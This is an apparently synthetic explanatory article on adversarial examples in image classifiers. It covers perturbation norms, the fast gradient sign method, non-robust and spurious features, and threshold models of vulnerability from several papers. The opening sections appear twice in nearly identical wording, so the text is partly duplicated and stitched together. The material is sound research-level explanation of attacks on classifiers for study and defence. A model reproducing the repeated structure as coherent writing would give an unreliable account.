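# How spurious components in learned features produce adversarial examples, and the thresholds at which vulnerability spreads

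## Adversarial examples, signal features and spurious components

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered with a small, deliberately chosen change so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on them concerns classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph to one of several classes. A classifier can label nearly all ordinary images correctly and still mislabel almost every one of them after changes too faint for a person to notice.

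One family of explanations attributes adversarial examples to learned weights that respond to properties other than the one that determines the true label. An attacker can exploit those responses. Some of these theories also predict thresholds, which are values of a quantity at which the share of vulnerable inputs rises steeply. That quantity might be the size of the attacker's change to the input or the weight the model gives to the irrelevant properties. The term "phase transition" applies only if the rise becomes a jump in a stated limit, such as infinitely many input dimensions.

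### One example, and how to measure it

In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014; picture reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, 2017). No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

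An image made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a perturbation δ is a vector added to that point. The ℓ∞ norm measures the size of δ as the largest change to any single number, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm measures it as the vector's ordinary length, √(Σδᵢ²). The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use, in the chosen norm.

The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make to an image. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each number by up to about 0.03, and changing all of them by that much gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker change just three numbers from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

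Standard accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. For an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured 94.1% standard accuracy and 0.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. The measured robust accuracy is an upper bound because nobody can check every perturbation. Researchers instead run an attack (here, 100 small steps along the gradient, kept within the budget), and a better attack could lower the number.

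### Features as functions and as directions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a real number, such as a score for how furry an image looks. The simplest features are linear functions f(x) = u·x, which give the position of the input x along a direction u in input space.

A linear classifier with two classes has one weight vector w and predicts from the sign of w·x (leaving out a constant offset). Suppose that the true label depends only on the input's position along a unit direction u. That position is the signal feature. Any learned w then splits into two parts,

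w = a·u + s·v,

where v is a unit direction at right angles to u. The term s·v is the spurious component, and s/a, taken without regard to sign, is the spurious-to-signal ratio. Moving an input along v changes the classifier's output and leaves the signal alone, so it is a label-preserving perturbation: the true label stays as it was, and if the prediction flips, the new prediction is an error.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but a small perturbation δ changes the output by roughly the gradient at the input times δ, so the gradient replaces w.

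### Why random noise fails and a chosen direction works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest perturbation, in ℓ2 norm, that would move an image into a wrong class of their choosing. This worked on every network and every image they tried. For example, they perturbed randomly picked photographs so that AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, classified them as "ostrich".

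Szegedy and colleagues also tested random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of the classifications were still correct. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to 0%. They guessed that adversarial inputs are too improbable for random sampling to find, yet so densely scattered, like the rational numbers among the reals, that one lies near almost every test image.

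A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a much simpler explanation. If an attacker can change each input coordinate of a linear classifier by at most ε (an ℓ∞ constraint), the strongest attack shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction that moves the output the desired way. Each shift contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the contributions add up without canceling, so with n weights of average magnitude m the output moves by εmn. The effect grows with the number of coordinates even though the limit on each coordinate stays fixed.

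If each coordinate instead gets a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size is ε times the ℓ2 length of w, or about εm√n if the weights have similar magnitudes. The chosen perturbation's effect is therefore roughly √n times as large as the random one's, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error of one such model, which told handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. A change of 0.25 is visible on these images, but people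 can still read them. On this account, adversarial inputs fill broad regions rather than pockets, because any sufficiently large step with a positive component along the gradient produces one.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the same gap appears in ℓ2. For a linear classifier, if an attacker can search only a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction is, with high probability, about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in the full space. Along a single random direction (m = 1), the perturbation must therefore be about √d times as long as the minimum, though the constants in the bound are looser than for large m. In a random subspace with 1% as many dimensions as the input space, it need only be about ten times as long as the minimum. The theorem extends to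 curved decision boundaries if their curvature is below a limit proportional to m/d.

Later measurements complicate the linear explanation for deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the boundaries between their linear regions can be computed exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) did this and found that an image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart lie in different regions, and that the adversarial direction crosses more region boundaries than a random one. This rules out the literal assumption of a single linear region around each input. It seems to me less damaging to the argument that many small input changes add up to a large change in the output, which only requires the gradient to keep pointing in roughly the same direction as the input moves.

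## Adversarial examples, signal features and spurious components

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph to one of several classes. A classifier can label nearly all ordinary images correctly and still mislabel almost every one of them after changes too faint for a person to notice.

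One family of explanations attributes adversarial examples to what the model has learned. The model's weights respond to the property that determines the true label, but also to other properties of the input, which an attacker can exploit. Some of these theories also predict thresholds at which the share of vulnerable inputs rises steeply as some quantity changes, such as the size of the attacker's change or the weight the model gives to those other properties. Such a rise is a "phase transition" only if it becomes a jump in a stated limit, such as infinitely many input dimensions.

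### One example, and how to measure it

In the best-known adversarial example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014; picture reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, 2017). The pattern changed no pixel value by more than 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

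An image made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a perturbation δ is a vector added to that point. Its size can be measured by the ℓ∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single number, or by the ℓ2 norm, √(Σδᵢ²), which is the vector's ordinary length. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use, in whichever norm applies.

The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make to an image. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change every number by about 0.03, and if they all change by that much, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, an attacker could instead change only three numbers from 0 to 1, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget.

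Standard accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly with no attacker present. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 had 94.1% standard accuracy and 0.7% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The 0.7% is an upper bound because researchers can't check every perturbation. They run an attack instead (here, 100 small steps along the gradient, kept within the budget), and a better attack could only lower the number.

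### Features as functions and as directions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a real number. For example, a function that scores how furry an image looks is a feature. The simplest features are linear functions f(x) = u·x, where u is a direction in input space and f(x) gives the position of the input along that direction.

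A linear classifier with two classes has one weight vector w and predicts from the sign of w·x (leaving out a constant offset). Suppose that the true label depends only on the input's position along a unit direction u. That position is the signal feature. Any learned w then splits into two parts,

w = a·u + s·v,

where v is a unit direction at right angles to u. The term s·v is the spurious component, and s/a, taken without regard to sign, is the spurious-to-signal ratio. Moving an input along v changes the classifier's output and leaves the signal alone. Such a move is a label-preserving perturbation: the true label stays as it was, so if a correct prediction flips, the new one is an error.

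Deep networks are nonlinear, but near a given input the output changes by roughly the gradient times δ, so the gradient at that input takes the place of w.

### Why random noise fails and a chosen direction works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest perturbation, measured in ℓ2 norm, that would make a network assign an image to a wrong class of their choosing. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried. For example, they perturbed randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, labelled them "ostrich".

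Szegedy and colleagues also tested random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of the classifications were still correct. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to 0%. They guessed that adversarial inputs are so improbable that random sampling misses them, yet so densely scattered, like the rational numbers among the reals, that one lies near almost every test image.

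A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a much simpler explanation. Against a linear classifier with n weights of average magnitude m, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε does best by shifting every input coordinate by ε, with the sign that pushes the output the desired way. Each coordinate then contributes ε|wᵢ| and nothing cancels, so the output moves by εmn, which grows with the number of coordinates even when ε is fixed.

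If each coordinate gets a random sign instead, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size is ε times the ℓ2 length of w, or about εm√n if the weights have similar magnitudes. The chosen perturbation therefore has an effect roughly √n times larger than the random one, or about 55 times larger for a CIFAR-10 image.

For neural networks, Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε according to the gradient's sign. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the method finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. One such model, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, had 99% error when attacked at ε = 0.25. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. A change of 0.25 is visible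 on these images, though people can still read them. On this account, adversarial inputs fill broad regions rather than small pockets, because any sufficiently large step with a positive component along the gradient can cause an error.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that the same gap appears in ℓ2. If an attacker on a linear classifier may search only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction is, with high probability, about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in the full space. A perturbation along a single random direction (m = 1) must therefore be on the order of √d times as long as the shortest one, but in a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, about ten times as long is enough. The theorem extends to curved decision boundaries if their curvature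 is below a limit proportional to m/d.

Later measurements complicate the linear explanation of adversarial examples in deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, so one can compute the exact boundaries between their linear regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart lie in different regions, with more boundaries along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This rules out the literal assumption of a single linear region around each input. It is less of a problem for the argument that many small input changes add up to a large change in output, which requires only that the gradient keep roughly the same direction as the input moves.

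The dependence on dimension has held up better. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) used image datasets built to isolate the effect of resolution. Adversarial examples became easier to craft as resolution rose, across several networks and defences. On one dataset, the average squared change per pixel needed for an attack was about fifteen times smaller at the highest resolution than at the lowest.

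High dimension alone can't fully explain adversarial examples. The √d gap holds for every linear classifier, including a perfect one with w = a·u and no spurious component. For that classifier, the shortest perturbation that flips the prediction also moves the input across the true boundary, so the new prediction is correct. For a linear classifier to have adversarial examples, w must contain something besides the signal.

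Adversarial training is the standard attempt to remove the cause of adversarial vulnerability. Each step perturbs training inputs, within the allowed budget, to raise the model's current loss, then updates the model on the perturbed inputs with their original labels. This trains the model to keep its worst-case loss low, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss only on unperturbed inputs.

In the 2014 experiments, adversarial training cut the deep network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random ±ε noise left the error at 86.2%, as the cancellation argument implies. Against the stronger attack of Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gives 61.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, but standard accuracy drops to 87.8%.

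### Four kinds of spurious component

The literature applies "spurious" and "non-robust" to at least four different things.

A non-robust feature predicts the label but is fragile. With labels y = ±1, Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most harmful change to each input that the budget allows. Non-robust features are useful but not robustly useful. If f is linear with weights uᵢ and y·f(x) averages ρ, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can lower that average by ε Σ|uᵢ|, so the feature becomes non-robust once ε exceeds ρ / Σ|uᵢ|. Non-robust features are not accidental, since they also predict labels on fresh data, and Ilyas and colleagues trained reasonably accurate classifiers on them alone.

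A pattern may also accompany the label in the training data without determining it. In an experiment in *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), every fox picture has a square in the top left corner and every cat picture has one in the top right. A model can separate the two classes by the squares, but moving a square does not turn a fox into a cat. Such a pattern need not be fragile. Erasing a solid, high-contrast square requires larger pixel changes than a small ℓ∞ perturbation allows. The problem arises when the model has to classify foxes without squares. A network may keep such a pattern even after learning the real signal, as happened in the simulations in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026).

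Memorised noise comes from having finitely many examples. Suppose each training input is xᵢ = yᵢ·u + ξᵢ, signal plus independent random noise, and the learner sets w to the average of yᵢxᵢ over N examples. Then

w = u + (1/N) Σ yᵢξᵢ.

The second term fits accidents of those N examples. It shrinks as N grows, and a fresh sample would give a different one.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half, made adversarial digits against a network trained on one half, and enlarged the perturbations by about 40%. A network with a different architecture, trained on the same half, misclassified 98% of those digits. A network with the original architecture, trained on the other half, misclassified 43%, compared with under 3% for random noise of equal size. Part of the attack's effect was evidently specific to the training sample, but a good part carried over to a network trained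 on different data.

Some vulnerability is also an accident of the particular training run. Crawford and colleagues call adversarial examples "adversarial bugs" if they hardly affect copies of the network trained from other random starting points. By their loosest cutoff, about 40% of successful attacks on their standard CIFAR-10 network looked like bugs at a budget of 3/255, and 0.2% did at 8/255. Bugs in this sense differ from memorised noise, because copies trained on the same data may memorise the same noise.

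The last kind is overlap between feature directions, which is unavoidable when a network represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition). Changing one feature then also changes the measured value of another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes vulnerability to the combined effect of many such changes, which can occur even when every feature involved is genuine.

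### A changed prediction or an actual error

Suppose a model predicts h(x) for an input x with true label c(x), and x is then changed to x′. Some papers count x′ as adversarial when the prediction changes, so that h(x′) ≠ h(x). Others require the model to be wrong about x′, so that h(x′) ≠ c(x′). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) explain in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that these definitions agree when the model was right about x and the change did not alter the true label. Imperceptible changes to correctly classified photographs normally meet both conditions.

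In general, the two definitions differ. A perfect classifier makes no errors, so no perturbation can produce one, but its prediction changes when a perturbation moves an input near the true boundary across it. This classifier can therefore look fragile under the first definition, which is based on changes in prediction.

The disagreement can also go the other way and be large, as in this special case of a theorem by Diochnos and colleagues. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the true label is 1 if the first two bits are both 1. The model has learned to predict 1 only if the first forty bits are all 1. Its prediction is almost always 0, and changing it takes about 20 bit flips on average. Producing an error takes only about one flip on average, because setting the first two bits to 1 makes the true label 1 while the prediction stays at 0.

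In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) perturbed images so slightly that the models' predictions provably could not change, but human labellers assigned the perturbed images to a different class. Insensitivity to a perturbation is therefore desirable only when the true class stays the same.

Experiments mostly use a third rule, h(x′) ≠ c(x), which compares the new prediction with the original label. They do so because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, labels for the perturbed points are usually unavailable. Robust accuracy is computed with this rule, which measures real errors only when the perturbations preserve the true label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) includes this requirement in its definition. When the requirement holds and the original prediction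 is correct, all three rules pick out the same inputs.

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, impose the same requirement and conclude that a single feature that the model uses but the true labelling ignores can be enough to destroy robustness. Their result depends on how they measure the size of a perturbation. They count only changes to the features that matter for the true label, so a move along an irrelevant feature has size zero, however far it goes. An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit on changes to the input does count such a move, and exploiting a spurious component with very little weight may require a larger change than the limit allows.

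## How the balance of signal and spurious weight sets vulnerability

How far an attacker must move an input along a spurious direction depends on how the classifier divides its weight between the signal and everything else. For a linear classifier on Gaussian data, we can calculate this distance in a few lines.

### Two directions

Let each input be

x = y·s·u + noise,

where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, u is the signal direction (a unit vector), and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction. The letter s now stands for the strength of the signal, not for a weight. The inputs form two round clouds whose centres lie 2s apart. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, with

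w = cos θ·u + sin θ·v,

where v is a unit vector at right angles to u. Its spurious-to-signal ratio is therefore tan θ. The spurious component here is pure dead weight, because an input's position along v is noise and carries no information about the label.

The classifier is right when y(w·x), the margin, is positive. The margin has mean s·cos θ and standard deviation σ, so the standard error (the share of inputs misclassified without an attack) is

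Φ(−s·cos θ/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

Now let an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε move inputs only at right angles to u, which leaves the signal untouched. The best use of the budget is to spend all of it along v, against the label. That lowers every margin by ε·sin θ, and the error becomes

Φ((ε·sin θ − s·cos θ)/σ).

The fraction of inputs on which a perturbation of length ε fools the classifier passes one half when ε·sin θ = s·cos θ, or tan θ = s/ε. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length s/tan θ to fool the classifier on half of all inputs, and doubling tan θ halves that length.

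With s = 10, σ = 1 and ε = 5, the threshold ratio is 2:

| Spurious-to-signal ratio | Standard error | Error when attacks must keep the signal fixed | Error when attacks may go in any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 1 | below 0.001% | 0.02% | 1.9% |
| 2 | below 0.001% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 94% | 97% |

An ordinary accuracy test would barely distinguish these four classifiers. Without an attacker, the spurious weight causes noticeable error only at much higher ratios, such as 10, where the standard error is 16%.

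In the last column, the attacker moves inputs along w, which lowers the margin by the full ε. Most of the extra misclassifications are also real errors, because a typical input starts 10 units from the true boundary, so a move of 5 leaves its true label unchanged. The third column understates the real vulnerability because the attacker there must hold the signal exactly fixed, which is stricter than preserving the label.

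### How abrupt the rise is

The attacked error can also be written as

Φ((R/σ)·sin(θ − θ*)), with R = √(s² + ε²) and tan θ* = s/ε.

The factor R/σ controls how steeply the error rises. In the example, R is about 11, and the attacked error climbs from 10% to 90% as the ratio goes from 1.5 to 2.75. If s and ε are both ten times larger and σ stays at 1, the same climb happens between 1.94 and 2.06. The rise becomes a phase transition, with the error jumping from 0 to 1 at the threshold, only in the limit where s and ε grow without bound relative to σ while s/ε stays fixed. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, so adding dimensions while holding s, ε, σ and θ fixed does not make the rise steeper.

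When noise is not equal in every direction, a classifier can be vulnerable without any increase in its standard error. If the noise has standard deviation σ_u along u and σ_v along v, the threshold stays at tan θ = s/ε, but the margin's standard deviation becomes √(σ_u²cos²θ + σ_v²sin²θ). If the inputs do not vary along v (σ_v = 0), the standard error is Φ(−s/σ_u) for any value of θ. The classifier could then have a ratio of 100, and an attacker could fool it on half of all inputs with a change of length 0.1, but no amount of ordinary test data would reveal this. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are directions of this kind, because they are black in almost every image.

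With equal noise this can't happen, because a classifier with 1% standard error must have s·cos θ of at least 2.33σ, and the median label-preserving perturbation, s·cos θ/sin θ, is at least that long. An ℓ2 length of 2.33σ is still small compared with the noise in a whole input, which has a length of about 55σ for 3,072 coordinates.

### Many small shifts

An ℓ∞ attacker gains far more from spurious weight if it is spread thinly. Suppose that u is a single coordinate axis and that v spreads evenly over d other coordinates, with entries of size 1/√d. If the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε∞, shifting one of them lowers the margin by ε∞·sin θ/√d, and shifting all d lowers it by ε∞·√d·sin θ. The attacked error is

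Φ((ε∞·√d·sin θ − s·cos θ)/σ),

and the threshold ratio is s/(ε∞√d). Had the same spurious weight sat on one coordinate, the attacker would have lowered the margin by only ε∞·sin θ. Spreading the weight helps the attacker by a factor of √d.

For 3,072 spurious coordinates and the earlier s and σ, an ε∞ of 0.09 reproduces the third column of the table. This is less than a tenth of the noise already in each coordinate. Raising ε∞ to 0.5 lowers the threshold ratio from 2 to 0.36. At that ε∞, a ratio of 0.1 reaches the threshold at 40,000 coordinates, fewer than the roughly 150,000 in a 224 × 224 colour image.

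### When the extra weight pays

In the two-direction model, a learner with unlimited data would learn θ = 0, because any spurious weight raises the standard error. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), however, constructs data on which the vulnerable weight improves standard accuracy.

Each input has one strong coordinate and d weak ones. The strong coordinate x₁ equals the label y with probability p (say 0.95) and −y otherwise. Each weak coordinate is Gaussian with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η is small, on the order of 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak coordinate matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁.

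An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak coordinate's mean from η·y to −η·y. The weak coordinates then look like those of the opposite class, and their average predicts the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong coordinate is ±1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly changes it. The spurious component here is thus a non-robust feature.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no choice of classifier avoids the problem. For ε of at least 2η, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

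(p/(1 − p))·δ.

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%. The theorem applies to nonlinear classifiers too, and it holds for any training set size.

Shifting the weak coordinates of an input from class +1 with x₁ = +1 produces an input distributed exactly like an ordinary one from class −1 whose strong coordinate is wrong. Any answer a classifier gives is right for one of these two inputs and wrong for the other. Since the strong coordinate is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, the classifier's robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times its standard error.

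A linear classifier can reach this limit. For example, it can put weight 1 on x₁ and weight r on the unit direction along which all the weak coordinates rise together. With p = 0.95 and η√d = 3, an attacker who leaves x₁ alone and reverses the weak coordinates reduces accuracy from 95.1% to 92.8% at r = 0.2, from 97.5% to 47.5% at r = 1/3, and from 99.9% to 2.2% at r = 1. Much as in the two-direction model, accuracy under attack collapses around a threshold ratio, but here standard accuracy rises with r, so training only for standard accuracy will push r past the threshold.

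Whether those attacked predictions are errors depends on what determines the true label. Someone who knew the distribution and saw only the attacked input would guess the opposite class, because the weak coordinates are better evidence than x₁. Calling the prediction wrong assumes that the original label still holds, as it does for a person who doesn't notice the faint pattern. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their construction rules out a classifier that is both robust and very accurate, although people seem to be both. They reply that people score below machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that a model may rely on such features even when a robust and accurate classifier exists.

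Adversarial training makes a classifier robust on these data but lowers its standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a soft-margin support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) when η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss over the whole distribution gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η. Minimising the adversarial loss instead lowers standard accuracy to p, but the classifier keeps that accuracy under attack for any ε below 1.

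They also trained linear classifiers on MNIST. The ordinary classifier put weight even on pixels that correlated weakly with the label, whereas the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below some threshold. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a fairly robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness. In deep networks, adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few MNIST examples but reduced it on full training sets, as it also did in the 2026 CIFAR-10 measurements by Crawford and colleagues.

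### Can one unnecessary feature be enough?

The threshold ratio s/ε shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. If the budget along v is unlimited, any nonzero spurious weight is enough to create vulnerability. This is essentially the situation in the 2016 theorem of Wang and colleagues.

They split the classifier into a feature extractor and a simple decision rule, and split the source of true labels (the "oracle", such as a human annotator) in the same way. A classifier is "strong-robust" if it almost always gives the same prediction for two inputs that the oracle labels alike and that lie close together in the oracle's feature space. Their main theorem shows that this is equivalent to requiring that inputs close in the oracle's feature space also be close in the classifier's. The condition fails if the classifier uses a feature that the oracle doesn't. If both use the same features, the classifier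 is strong-robust even if the two measure distance with different norms.

Robustness is separate from accuracy. A classifier that extracts all the oracle's features plus one more can be perfectly accurate but not strong-robust, while one that extracts only some of the oracle's features is strong-robust but inaccurate. An extreme case of the second kind is a classifier that gives every input the same label.

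The theorem assumes that inputs close together in the classifier's own features get the same prediction with probability 1. This excludes inputs near the decision boundary, which the Gaussian clouds above always contain. Read literally, the theorem also implies that a classifier is vulnerable if it extracts an unnecessary feature, even if its decision rule ignores that feature. In the two-direction model, such a classifier has θ = 0, and no movement along v can fool it. The claim is more plausible for features that the decision depends on.

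### Consistent attacks in high dimensions

The two-direction model takes the classifier's angle as given and places the two classes well apart. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, drop both simplifications. They define a consistent attack as a perturbation within the budget that changes the model's prediction but not the target score, which is the number the true rule uses to determine the label. For a linear target with weights w*, the perturbation must therefore be perpendicular to w*.

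Let w be the model's weights and w⊥ the part of w at right angles to w*. A consistent attack on x exists exactly when

ε·D ≥ |w·x|.

Here D is the distance from w⊥ to the line through w*, measured in the norm dual to the attacker's. The dual norm is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attacker and ℓ1 (the sum of absolute values) for an ℓ∞ attacker. Against an ℓ2 attacker, D is the length of w⊥, which is sin θ when w has unit length. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, D generalises the factor √d·sin θ to signals spread over many coordinates.

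For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ, it follows that a consistent attack exists with probability

2Φ(ε·D/√(wᵀΣw)) − 1.

With equal noise σ in every direction and an ℓ2 attacker, this becomes 2Φ(ε·sin θ/σ) − 1. The formula contains neither signal strength nor a threshold ratio. The inputs form a single cloud centred on the boundary, so many have tiny margins, and the vulnerable share rises smoothly from zero as either ε or θ increases. At a ratio of 1 and a budget of one σ, it is 52%. The threshold in the two-direction model therefore depends on the gap between the classes. Without a gap, vulnerability still depends on the ratio, but there is no critical value below which inputs are safe.

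If the ℓ2 budget ε stays fixed, vulnerability grows with the input dimension d. Vilucchio and colleagues set σ to 1/√d, so that an input has a length of about 1 in any dimension. The ratio ε/σ then grows like √d, and the probability that a consistent perturbation changes the prediction tends to 1 for every classifier that is not perfectly aligned with the target. In 10,000 dimensions, a classifier whose weight vector has a correlation of 0.99 with w* has a spurious-to-signal ratio of only 0.14, but consistent ℓ2 perturbations a tenth as long as the input change its prediction on 84% of inputs. To avoid this trivial limit, they shrink the ℓ2 budget in proportion to 1/√d in the rest of their analysis.

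Vulnerability depends on where the spurious weight lies as well as how much there is. When inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, a classifier with its spurious weight in the low-variance directions is more vulnerable than an equally well-aligned one with that weight in high-variance directions. As the σ_v calculation above shows, weight in a low-variance direction increases the attacker's effect on the output but does not spread out the margins.

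Vilucchio and colleagues distinguish three error rates. The ordinary robust error allows any perturbation within the budget. The consistent robust error allows only consistent perturbations, but still counts inputs that the model misclassified before the attack. The consistent boundary error excludes those inputs, so it measures only the errors that the attack causes. When the target assigns labels without randomness, the consistent robust error at budget ε equals the ordinary robust error at a smaller budget, which is ε·sin θ for ℓ2. Keeping the score fixed reduces the attacker's effective budget by about 30% when the ratio is 1 and by 86% when it is 0.14. A benchmark that permits all perturbations therefore overstates consistent vulnerability most for the best-aligned models.

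They also derive exact limits for these errors when w comes from training on n examples, with n and d growing in proportion. Simulations with d = 500 agree closely with the formulas. When there are as many examples as dimensions, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1/√d, about as large as the noise in one coordinate, brings the error to roughly 50%. More examples lower the consistent error faster than the ordinary robust error because they improve the alignment. Under these assumptions, however, the alignment is never perfect with a finite number of examples per dimension.

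Models with more parameters than the task requires can be studied by giving the learner p noisy features computed from d hidden variables and letting the attacker perturb the hidden variables. As p increased over a moderate range, the consistent boundary error stayed flat or rose slightly, while the consistent robust error fell. In the limit of extremely large p, an expansion predicts that both trends reverse. Whether extra parameters help therefore depends on which error one measures and how many parameters there already are, which may explain some of the contradictory reports about large networks.

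Three experiments go beyond the linear theory's Gaussian data or linear learner. A two-layer network with 256 hidden units, trained on the same synthetic data, reproduced the moderate-range trends. On MNIST (0 versus 1) and Fashion-MNIST (sandals versus ankle boots), the boundary error again rose with p, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data. In both image tests, a linear classifier fitted to random features of the images supplied the "true" labels. This made the target score computable, but nobody has checked the image trends against human labels. Requiring an unchanged score is stricter than requiring an unchanged label, so the consistent errors are lower bounds on label-preserving vulnerability.

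### A threshold near the training points

In all these linear models, the spurious direction is the same at every input. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) studies a classifier that is linear in a large set of features but not in the input, and finds a sharp threshold in the classifier's weight on the true feature.

The input is a number x between −1 and 1, and the true label is +1 everywhere, so no perturbation changes it. The learner gets n evenly spaced points, all labelled +1. It fits them exactly with a weighted sum of a constant and a very large number of sines and cosines, choosing the exact fit with the smallest weighted norm. The constant is the signal feature. The spurious components are cosines that equal 1 at every training point, known in signal processing as aliases of the constant. Because they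 are indistinguishable from the constant on the training data, the minimum-norm fit uses some of each.

The fitted function is a flat level c, contributed almost entirely by the constant, plus a tall narrow spike at each training point, where the aliases all peak together and bring the total to 1. Beside each spike, the curve dips below the flat level by about 21% of the spike's height. The lowest value is therefore about

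c − 0.21(1 − c),

which is negative once c falls below roughly one sixth. At a training point, the spurious part of the output is then about five times as large as the signal part. The dips are so narrow that a random test point almost never lands in one. But there is one beside every training point, and an attacker who can move x by the distance between neighbouring training points will always find it.

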